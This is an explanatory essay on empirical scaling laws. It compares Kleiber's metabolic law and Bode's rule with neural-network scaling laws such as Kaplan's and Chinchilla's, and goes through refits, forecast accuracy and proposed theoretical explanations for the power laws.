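An animal's basal metabolic rate is the energy it uses per day at rest. Nineteenth-century biologists expected it to grow as body mass to the power 2/3, because animals produce heat throughout their bodies and lose it through their skin. When a body grows without changing shape, its surface area grows as the 2/3 power of its volume. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* recounts that Sarrus and Rameaux proposed the idea in 1839 and Rubner checked it on dogs in 1883. In 1932 Max Kleiber found a power nearer 3/4. An animal with 100 times the mass of another uses about 32 times the energy under Kleiber's law, compared with about 22 times under the older one.

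Reanalyses have not settled the exponent. *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies* reports that an exponent close to 3/4 best fits the data that Kleiber and his contemporary Brody collected. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* cites several later studies whose data agree better with 2/3, although most physiologists took 3/4 for granted. *Modeling the oxygen uptake, transport and consumption in an estivating terrestrial snail* reports that Glazier reviewed published data and found significant deviations from both values.

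The two exponents are hard to tell apart because they differ by only 1/12. Over a hundredfold range of mass, their predictions differ by a factor of 1.5. Even from a 20-gram mouse to a four-tonne elephant, a 200,000-fold range, they differ by a factor of only 2.8. Which exponent fits better therefore depends heavily on the largest and smallest species in the sample, and on whether those animals were at rest, fasting and at a comfortable temperature. *Metabolic scaling* lists the difficulty of getting valid measurements as one reason the debate continues.

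It also questions whether biologists should fit a straight line to such scattered points. If the true relation curves on logarithmic axes, a straight-line fit gives an average slope for the animals sampled. Two teams with different samples could then report different exponents without either making a mistake.

In 1997 West, Brown and Enquist proposed an explanation for the exponent 3/4, based on the network of blood vessels. They assumed that capillaries are the same in every mammal, so that metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries, N. Suppose each larger vessel splits into n branches that together have the same cross-section as the parent, and each branch is shorter than the parent by a factor of n^(1/3), which lets the network fill the body. Then each level of vessels holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the next level away from the heart, and the aorta holds about N^(1/3)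 times as much as all the capillaries together. The capillaries' volume is proportional to N, so the total blood volume grows as N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3). If blood is a fixed share of body mass M, then N, and therefore metabolic rate, is proportional to M^(3/4).

But Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008), in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, showed that the model gives 3/4 only in the limit of infinite body size. The derivation above requires the large vessels to hold nearly all the blood. Friction matters more in the smallest vessels, so the model uses a different branching rule there, which gives every level the same volume. A network made only of such vessels would have an exponent close to 1. The model's prediction therefore depends on the sizes of the animals, and Savage and colleagues say that people who overlooked this misunderstood each other's arguments.

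*An explanation of the relationship between mass, metabolic rate and characteristic length* lists other explanations, including network theories that allow any exponent from 2/3 to 3/4 and a theory based on the limits set by surface and volume that allows any exponent from 2/3 to 1. With so many theories available, producing the measured exponent isn't much evidence for any one of them.

### Tests that need no explanation

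**Prediction beyond the fitted range.** A correct prediction shows that a formula does more than repeat the data it was built from. Other formulas may still predict nearly the same thing, as the case of Ceres shows, so the most useful predictions are those on which competing formulas differ. One success also doesn't guarantee another. Uranus fit Bode's rule and doubled the range over which it had worked, but Neptune, the next planet, did not fit.

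The number of predictions also matters. In 2013 Bovaird and Lineweaver fitted a generalised Titius-Bode relation to 68 planetary systems around other stars. It fitted 96% of them about as well as it fits the Solar System, or better, and they used it to predict 97 undiscovered planets. A later search found five candidates. Some of the others may be too small to see or may never pass in front of their stars, but five was still fewer than the relation led astronomers to expect, so its good fits had been a poor guide to its predictions.

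A match is less likely to be a coincidence when the formula has few fitted constants. Balmer's formula had one and matched four spectral lines to one part in 40,000. Bode's rule had three for six planets, missed some by nearly 5%, and needed special treatment for Mercury. The statistician Bradley Efron, whom Hayes and Tremaine quote, described the exercise as "fitting a three-parameter curve of uncertain form to ten points with three exceptions". The count should also include exceptions, changes of unit like Dumas's, and formulas that someone tried and discarded. In 1913 Mary Blagg replaced Bode's rule with one that put Neptune within 0.2% of its true distance, but it contained a correction curve that she had drawn through the known planets and moons. Even a formula with few fitted constants can be false, and Balmer's simple extension to other series was badly wrong.

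One sign of a lasting law is that its residuals, the differences between the measured values and the ones it gives, have no pattern. If the smallest and largest animals both lie above Kleiber's line and the medium-sized ones below it, the line should be a curve. However, a pattern can also mean that a law is incomplete but worth keeping. For example, oxygen-16 is about 0.8% lighter than 16 hydrogen atoms, chlorine-35 is about 0.9% lighter than 35, and iron-56 is about 0.9% lighter than 56. Physicists now explain the missing mass by the energy that a nucleus gives off as it forms. Finding no pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, since almost any smooth curve looks straight if the range is short or the scatter is large.

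The result of comparing a law with rival formulas depends heavily on the rivals chosen, and a law that beats all of them may still lose to one nobody has thought of. Hayes and Tremaine review three earlier attempts to decide whether Bode's rule was real. Good (1969) compared it with planets scattered at random on a logarithmic scale and got odds between 300 to 1 and 700 to 1 in its favour. Efron (1971) compared it with planets whose separations grow with distance from the Sun, and the odds fell to 8 to 5. Conway and Zelenka (1988) used Efron's rival, ignored only Pluto, and got about even odds. Hayes and Tremaine object that Efron's rival has no physical basis and was suggested by Bode's rule itself. Their own requirement, that planets not sit too close together, is a better choice because there is reason to expect it whether or not Bode was right.

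In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalisation can have it despite exceptions or a limited range. The concept therefore suits approximate laws, which would fail any test of universal truth. Woodward also holds that invariance is what allows a generalisation to explain things, whether or not anyone calls it a law.

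If something moved Mars out to 2 AU, Kepler's third law would give its new period, 2.83 years, while Bode's rule would have one more exception. Kepler's law also holds for asteroids and spacecraft at any distance from the Sun, but Bode's rule applies only to the bodies someone has chosen to count. Kleiber's law is somewhere in between. *Metabolic scaling* reports some agreement since the 1960s that a consistent relation holds at least among warm-blooded animals, but many biologists doubt that it is universal.

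A law that has survived many changes can still fail under one that nobody has tried, and researchers have to judge which changes are relevant. Astronomers were limited in what they could try, since they couldn't make Jupiter heavier and see whether a law about the Solar System still held. Researchers who study neural networks can test a law more freely by retraining a network with different data, a different width or a different learning rate, as long as they can afford the computing.

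## What do neural scaling laws predict, and where have they misled?

Developers can usually afford to train a large language model at full size only once, so they can't compare different versions at that size. Instead, they train many small models, fit a scaling law to their losses, and extend the curve to the size they plan to train.

The law relates the loss to the number of parameters, N, the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), D, and the compute, C, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training. C is roughly 6ND because running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more. Researchers usually give the loss in nats, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats therefore corresponds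 to a typical p of about 0.135.

### The first power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error changes with training set size in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. The error followed a power law in all four, with exponents "yet to be explained by theoretical work".

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and compute. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's width and depth made little difference over a wide range.

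Kaplan and colleagues also drew practical advice from the laws. A fixed compute budget fixes 6ND, so a larger model means a shorter training run. They recommended training a very large model on a fairly modest amount of data and stopping well before the loss levels off. In their fit, the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

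### A formula for size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question with more than 400 new models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a text. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

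Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

More than four-fifths of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens would need similar compute (5.9 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule, compared with 5.0 × 10²³), and the formula gives it

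1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Making the model four times smaller adds 0.03 to the loss, but the extra text takes off 0.09.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model and called it Chinchilla. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a large collection of texts. It also correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. But they had also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and the new optimiser lowers the loss by itself, so the comparison with Gopher did not test the formula alone. They ran a cleaner test at 10²¹ operations, where their analysis predicted that the best model size was 2.86 billion parameters and Kaplan and colleagues' analysis predicted 4.68 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

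### Models too large for their data

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. The earlier estimate was 0.73. When compute grows 100-fold, the best model becomes 10 times larger with an exponent of 0.50 and 29 times larger with 0.73.

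In the two years after the 2020 paper, developers used most of their extra compute to make models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. The ratio was 1.1 for Gopher and 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla paper estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

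The law was only partly responsible for this. Megatron-Turing NLG took about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Scaling up from GPT-3 with Kaplan and colleagues' exponents would have given a model with about 365 billion parameters, trained on about 390 billion tokens. Its developers went well beyond this, making the model three times as large as GPT-3 and training it on slightly less text.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the exponent was wrong because of the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and the 2020 study used a schedule of the same length for every model. Partway through a long schedule, the loss is higher than it would be at the same point in a run planned to end there, so short runs looked worse than they would have with shorter schedules.

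Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 law on two datasets and found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential. They traced the discrepancy with Chinchilla's law to the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the tuning of the optimiser for each model size. After they corrected these, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

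*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explained most of the discrepancy between the two laws without training any language models. The 2020 Kaplan study had left the embedding parameters, a table that holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, out of its count of model size. This omission makes model size seem to grow much faster than it does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network with two layers of width 100 has about 240,000 parameters in its layers and 5 million in the table. A network with 100 layers of width 10,000 has about 120 billion in its layers and only half a billion in the table. From the smaller network to the larger, the total number of parameters grows 23,000-fold, but the number outside the table grows 500,000-fold.

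Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models. The models ranged from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting the embedding table, which is close to the range used in 2020. When they fitted a power law using the 2020 way of counting, the exponent came out close to 0.73. The slope of the fitted line depended on the sizes sampled, as may also have happened with Kleiber's law. The Chinchilla results may have a milder form of the same problem. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their smallest and largest runs gave different projections, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for large compute budgets.

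### Errors in the Chinchilla constants

The formula that corrected the 2020 advice also had mistakes. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot in the file. They fitted the same formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

Part of the difference came from rounding. The original fit had β = 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The rest arose because the fitting program stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. It minimised the average error over the runs instead of the sum, which made the remaining improvements small enough to trigger its stopping rule.

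There was already a clue in the published paper, which gave an uncertainty interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for an exponent it estimated at 0.46. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require over 600,000 training runs, and the paper probably used fewer than 500.

| | Chinchilla, published constants | Gopher, published constants | Chinchilla, refit | Gopher, refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
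| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.251 | 0.075 | 0.132 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

The refit still puts Chinchilla ahead, but cuts its predicted advantage from 0.057 to 0.026. It also resolves a contradiction. With the published constants, the formula's best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. With the refitted constants, the formula also gives about 20. If a developer makes a model 1% smaller and trains it on 1% more tokens, compute stays the same, the size term in the loss rises by about α% and the data term falls by about β%. At the best split, these changes cancel. For Chinchilla, the published constants give a rise of 0.00028 and a fall of 0.00046, so the model should have been even smaller. With the refitted constants,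 both changes are 0.00028.

B grew fivefold in the refit, yet neither predicted loss moved by more than 0.04, because the effects of a larger B and a larger β nearly cancel over the range of the data. The individual constants are therefore much less certain than the losses calculated from them, which makes it hard to test a theory against the constants. Bohr could check his theory against Balmer's constant because spectroscopists had measured it so well. In 2022, a theory of neural networks that gave β = 0.28 exactly would have seemed a success, even though that value came from a fitting error.

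### Outside the fitted conditions

Many developers now deliberately ignore the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. A small model costs less to run, so it can be worth training one on far more text than the ratio suggests.

To forecast the loss of such a model, researchers need small runs at several ratios. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, both terms of the formula become power laws in N, and researchers cannot determine from the fit how much each term contributes to the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests formulas fitted at a single ratio against losses at other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 78% of the variation in those losses, and the 2020 formula for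 50%.

The Chinchilla formula also cannot represent overfitting. For a fixed amount of data D, the predicted loss always falls as the number of parameters N grows, but a real model that is too large for its data can memorise the data and do worse on new examples. In *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), networks trained on fixed sets of handwritten digits overfitted as N grew. Hoffmann and colleagues were less likely to see this because none of the runs in their analysis went through the whole dataset even once.

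### How accurate are the forecasts?

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with up to 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate. This was a real prediction across a very large range of compute, but it covered one number for one model, and OpenAI checked it itself.

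Later tests of scaling laws have been more open. Marin, an open community that trains language models, registered a forecast of the final loss before it trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one of the smaller models in the series. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted the same kind of law to models of particle-collision data, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The law's predictions for these models were off by at most 0.66%.

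These forecasts look better than they are when their errors are given as percentages of the total loss, because most of that loss is a floor that scaling cannot reduce. In the refit, the floor accounts for 1.82 of Chinchilla's 1.97 nats, which leaves 0.15 nats of avoidable loss. An error of 1% in the total would be an eighth of the avoidable loss and three-quarters of the predicted difference between Chinchilla and Gopher. An error of 0.2% is small even as a share of the avoidable loss.

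Marin's success also depended on more than the Chinchilla formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest runs in the series, using the 81 smaller runs as data. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average. A plain fit of the Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149 nats, several times the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. Correcting the plain fit with a machine-learning model that took each run's settings as input reduced the error to 0.009 nats. This correction is weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance, but it indicates that the formula missed a pattern in the results.

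Leaving out the floor is a worse mistake. Pythia is a public series of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law without a floor to the five smallest Pythia models, and the fit underestimated the largest model's loss by 0.50 nats. Adding a floor reduced the average error on a word-prediction test from 22% to 6% for models trained on one version of the data, and from 22% to 10% for models trained on another.

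Even when scaling formulas include a floor on the loss, a good fit does not show which one to use for extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the Chinchilla formula. On one set of runs, both formulas accounted for at least 99.5% of the variation in loss. For models larger than those in the fit, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times the alternative's, but the two did about equally well in the farthest extrapolation.

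### Tuning and the unknown floor

A scaling law describes models whose training settings, such as the learning rate, suit their size. To measure how much this matters, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. With only 4 random combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and an accurate one required 256. Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

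Given these results, defenders of scaling laws can easily excuse any failure by blaming poor tuning. They need separate evidence that the tuning was poor, just as Prout's defenders needed evidence that chlorine was a mixture. Lourie and colleagues have a way to test the tuning without assuming that the scaling law is true. Once a random search gets close to the best settings, its lowest losses should follow a particular statistical distribution.

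Long extrapolations are still risky even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. The floor matters little for small models, whose avoidable loss is large, but it eventually makes up nearly all of the predicted loss as models grow.

They ran into this problem when they compared two designs of the transformer, the standard network for language. The first applies a rescaling step called normalisation before certain parts of each layer, and the second applies it after them. The first worked better at the sizes they tried. If they let each design have its own floor, the fitted curves crossed, predicting that the second would do better at larger sizes. If they assumed a common floor, the curves did not cross. They could not tell from their data which assumption was right,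 so they preferred the first design because it performed better at sizes near those they had tested and was easier to tune.

### Whole loss curves

A standard scaling law predicts only the loss at the end of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a regularity in the whole loss curve. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and on records of chess games, each for roughly the length that makes the best use of compute. They subtracted the estimated floor from each loss curve, divided the remainder by its final value, and measured time as a fraction of the run. The curves for all model sizes then fell on top of one another, which physicists call a collapse.

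If the loss is a sum of power laws, as in the Chinchilla formula, the curves have to collapse. At the best split between size and data, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the size term and the data term keep the same ratio at every scale. After a fraction x of the training, the size term already has its final value and the data term is x^(−β) times its final value. Dividing the avoidable loss at that point by the avoidable loss at the end gives

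(r x^(−β) + 1)/(r + 1), with r = α/β

The expression no longer depends on N. If both exponents were 0.35, for example, models of every size would have 14% more avoidable loss halfway through training than at the end.

This argument works for a constant learning rate. When the learning rate falls during training, the curves stop following power laws, but the collapse becomes tighter. For as much as the last half of training, the rescaled curves of different models differed by less than the unscaled avoidable losses of one model trained several times with different random numbers. This is possible because each rescaled curve has been divided by its own final loss. A run whose loss is high by chance late in training tends to finish high as well, so the division cancels much of the random variation. Qiu and colleagues use a simplified model of the noise in training to explain why the curves still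 collapse when the learning rate falls.

Developers could use the collapse to catch mistakes that barely change the final loss. In the chess experiments, the best number of training tokens grew as model size to the power of about 1.02. When Qiu and colleagues used a power of 1.2 instead, the final losses got only slightly worse, but the curves clearly separated. The largest of these models was still about 2,000 times smaller than GPT-3, so the method needs testing at the sizes where it would save the most money.

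### From loss to performance on tasks

A low loss is useful to people who use a language model only if it leads to correct answers. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of models of many sizes. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

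Sudden jumps can come from the way a task is scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, will give a correct answer 11% of the time. This rises to 35% at 90% per token and 60% at 95%. A steady improvement in predicting tokens then looks abrupt in the score. But Lourie, Hu and Cho note that some tasks still show jumps when scored in other ways.

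The trends also depend on details of the experiment. On common-sense questions, one research group's scores rose and fell, while another's followed a clean scaling law, although the groups shared several training datasets. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task. Some irregularities may come from limited data. For one task, the trend was invisible in models with a narrow range of losses and became clearer over a wider range. Lourie, Hu and Cho drew on only two projects, so the 39% rate may not hold elsewhere.

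Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if their designs differ, and their own two transformer designs fitted this pattern on several tasks. The pattern is compatible with the irregular trends, because two models with equal losses can have equal scores even when nobody can predict the score at a lower loss. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs without forecasting any scores, but not to choose between two training datasets, because models trained on different data can have the same loss and different abilities.

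## Why does test loss follow a power law?

Most proposed explanations attribute the power law in test loss to a power law in the data, but some recent ones attribute it to the network and its training. The exponent should be nearly the same for, say, children's stories and encyclopaedia articles if the network is responsible, but differ if the data are.

### The dimension of the data

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. Suppose they lie near a smooth surface whose dimension, d, is far smaller. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov credit Sharma and Kaplan, and also Bahri and colleagues, with showing that such a surface leads to scaling laws.

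A simple version of the argument treats a network with N parameters as dividing the surface into about N patches and fitting a flat function on each. Halving the width of every patch takes twice as many patches on a line, four times as many on a two-dimensional surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The patch width therefore shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a flat fit to a curved function grows as the square of the patch width, and the avoidable loss grows roughly as the square of the error, so

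avoidable loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

If d is 4, doubling the model halves the avoidable loss. If d is 40, doubling the model removes only 7% of it.

Testing this means measuring d without the loss curve and checking the result against a reliable exponent. For language, the exponent is uncertain. Barkeshli and colleagues mention an earlier fit with an exponent of 0.07, which would require d to be about 57, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent for model size, 0.348, would require about 11. The earlier fit left out the floor on the loss, and when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted six Pythia models with and without a floor, the exponents differed by nearly a factor of two.

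They also doubt that the argument applies to text, because sequences of separate tokens don't obviously lie on a surface. A defender could reply that the network turns tokens into lists of numbers, which might lie on one. But d would then depend on the network as well as the data, and would be harder to know before training.

### Common patterns first

In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network has many separate patterns to learn, whose frequencies follow a power law. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) lists several artificial tasks for which theorists have since proved a version of this idea.

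Suppose that the kth most common pattern matters in a share of predictions proportional to k^−(a+1), that every unlearned pattern adds the same amount to the loss each time it matters, and that the network learns the most common patterns first. After it has learned n patterns, the remaining loss is proportional to the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k above n. This sum is close to the area under the curve k^−(a+1) from n onwards, which is n^(−a)/a, so the remaining loss falls as n^(−a).

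With a = 0.5, for example, the frequencies fall as k^(−1.5), and the sum over all patterns is 2.61. The patterns after the 100th contribute 0.20 to this sum, those after the 400th contribute 0.10, and those after the 10,000th contribute 0.02. Each fourfold increase in the number of patterns learned halves the remainder. The network can learn each pattern suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly, which would fit the jumps in performance on some tasks.

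If each pattern takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^(−a). If a pattern must appear a fixed number of times in the training data for the network to learn it, the rarest pattern it can learn from D tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/D. Then n grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)), so the exponent for data is smaller than the exponent for model size.

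This can be tested without counting patterns, because one exponent determines the other. The published Chinchilla exponent for model size, 0.34, implies 0.25 for data, not far from the published 0.28. But the refit changed the model-size exponent to 0.348, which implies 0.26 for data, and the data exponent to 0.366. The match was even worse when Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on web text, with average exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.51 for data. The idea could still be right if the number of parameters or examples per pattern varies, but then it would make no definite prediction about the second exponent.

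Explanations based on the data's spectrum use the same sum. A spectrum is the amount the data varies along each of many independent directions, and for natural images it falls roughly as a power law. In linear models and kernel regression, training fits the strongest directions first, and the remaining loss comes from the weaker ones. Researchers can measure a spectrum before training, but they have no agreed list of the patterns in a language.

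Cagnetta and colleagues object that these theories keep a model's features fixed, while language models learn theirs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the exponent can depend on data preprocessing and on whether the network learns features. An exponent calculated from the spectrum of the raw data could therefore be wrong for a network that learns features.

### Predicting the exponent from text

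Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent from two measurable properties of language. To use a token n places back, a network has to detect that tokens n places apart are correlated. In a text of D tokens, measured correlations fluctuate by chance by about 1/√D, which hides any weaker correlation. If the true correlation falls as n^(−c), the greatest distance at which the network can detect it grows as D^(1/(2c)).

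More context also makes the next token less uncertain. Suppose that this uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−h). Putting the greatest usable distance in place of n gives

avoidable loss ∝ D^(−h/(2c))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured h = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. Training on ten times as much text should let the network use context 3.7 times as long and remove 35% of the avoidable loss. For a set of Wikipedia articles, they measured h = 0.265 and c = 0.94, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.141 ± 0.025.

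Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the uncertainties, for fits that used up to the first 10 of 12 points on the stories and all 8 on the articles. They also plotted a learning curve for each context length and rescaled the curves using only h and c, after which the curves fell close to a single curve. This is stronger evidence than one slope, because a wrong value of c or h would usually separate the curves. The exception was a LLaMA-style model, whose curves came together better with c between 0.6 and 0.7. With c in that range, the formula would give an exponent of about 0.25, yet the model's total loss still agreed with 0.185. They do not explain this difference.

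The prediction requires a trained network as well as text. Almost every long context is unique, so nobody can count them reliably. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated h from the losses of a network trained on their largest dataset. They did not fit h to the scaling law, and networks of quite different designs gave the same value. Still, a developer who wanted to forecast a scaling law this way would first need to train at least one good model.

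The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within its reach, so more data helps mainly by extending that reach. Cagnetta and colleagues found evidence for this at distances up to 12 tokens, but expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. Their largest datasets let the networks use only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models can take in more than 100,000. In the Wikipedia articles, the correlation falls at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the scaling exponent for those articles should also change once a network has enough data to use more distant tokens.

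### A power law from data without one

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on data without power laws. The data came from random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 random links. At each step the walk follows a randomly chosen link, and the transformer has to predict the next point. Most points have a similar number of links, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so neither follows a power law.

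The loss still followed a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The power law's squared error was about 7 times smaller than an exponential curve's when model size varied, and 24 times smaller when the amount of data varied, but an exponential is a weak baseline.

Ordinary statistics partly explains the power law. A program that counted how often each step occurs would estimate every probability with an error of about 1/√D. The avoidable loss grows as the square of the error, so it would fall as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. The transformer's loss fell more slowly than that, and counting does not explain the exponent for model size. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activity even when the data have none.

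They then repeated the experiment on data that increasingly resembled real language. The simplest was text in which each word depended only on the previous one. They also used text generated by transformers with one or two layers.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random walks without power laws | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Each word chosen from the previous one | 0.98 | 0.55 |
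| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These results show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data don't. But the data may still be important, since the exponent for model size halved while the network remained a two-layer transformer.

The network's settings may also matter. The runs on real text in the table used a rule that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the network's width. With the standard rule, the exponent for model size was 0.35 instead of 0.50. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and the number of examples per step, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Barkeshli and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

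### Explanations from the network

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that the power law comes from how a model stores information. A language model of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers, and each feature of the text as a direction in that m-dimensional space. Only m directions can all be at right angles, but models store many more features than that, which researchers call superposition, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. The average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m, so if the loss from interference is proportional to it, doubling the width halves that loss. Liu, Liu and Gore find that superposition produces a power law for a wide range of data.

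*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) adds an argument about depth. If ℓ layers make similar corrections with independent errors, averaging them leaves a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ, where m is the width. When width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, and the losses from limited width and limited depth both fall as N^(−1/3). In a simplified network, the loss could also fall as 1/ℓ³, and Liu and Gore chose 1/ℓ because it matched real language models better.

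*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same exponent for training time. It proposes softmax as the cause, the step that turns a network's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly 1, so a network that should be nearly certain has to keep increasing the differences between its scores.

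A toy calculation shows how this can give one-third. Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly and training only multiplies all its scores by a growing factor s. A prediction still has a noticeable loss if the original gap between its two highest scores is less than about 1/s. If small gaps of every size are equally common, the share of such predictions is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to s is then proportional to 1/s², and gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to that slope, so s³ grows in proportion to training time t. The avoidable loss therefore falls as t^(−1/3), which means that halving it takes eight times as much training.

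Large language models usually see each piece of text about once, so training time and data grow together. Liu and Gore therefore expect the exponent for data to be about one-third too. On this view, the content of the data changes the coefficients of the law but not its exponents. The exponents for model size and data combine to give an exponent of one-sixth for compute, so halving the avoidable loss takes 64 times as much compute.

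The measured exponents are close to these fractions. Liu and Gore fitted the training curves of four Pythia models and found exponents for time between 0.31 and 0.37. The Chinchilla exponent for data is 0.28 as published and 0.366 as refitted, on either side of one-third. Barkeshli and colleagues got an exponent for compute of 0.16 from the Chinchilla data, using a fitting method that does not assume the Chinchilla formula.

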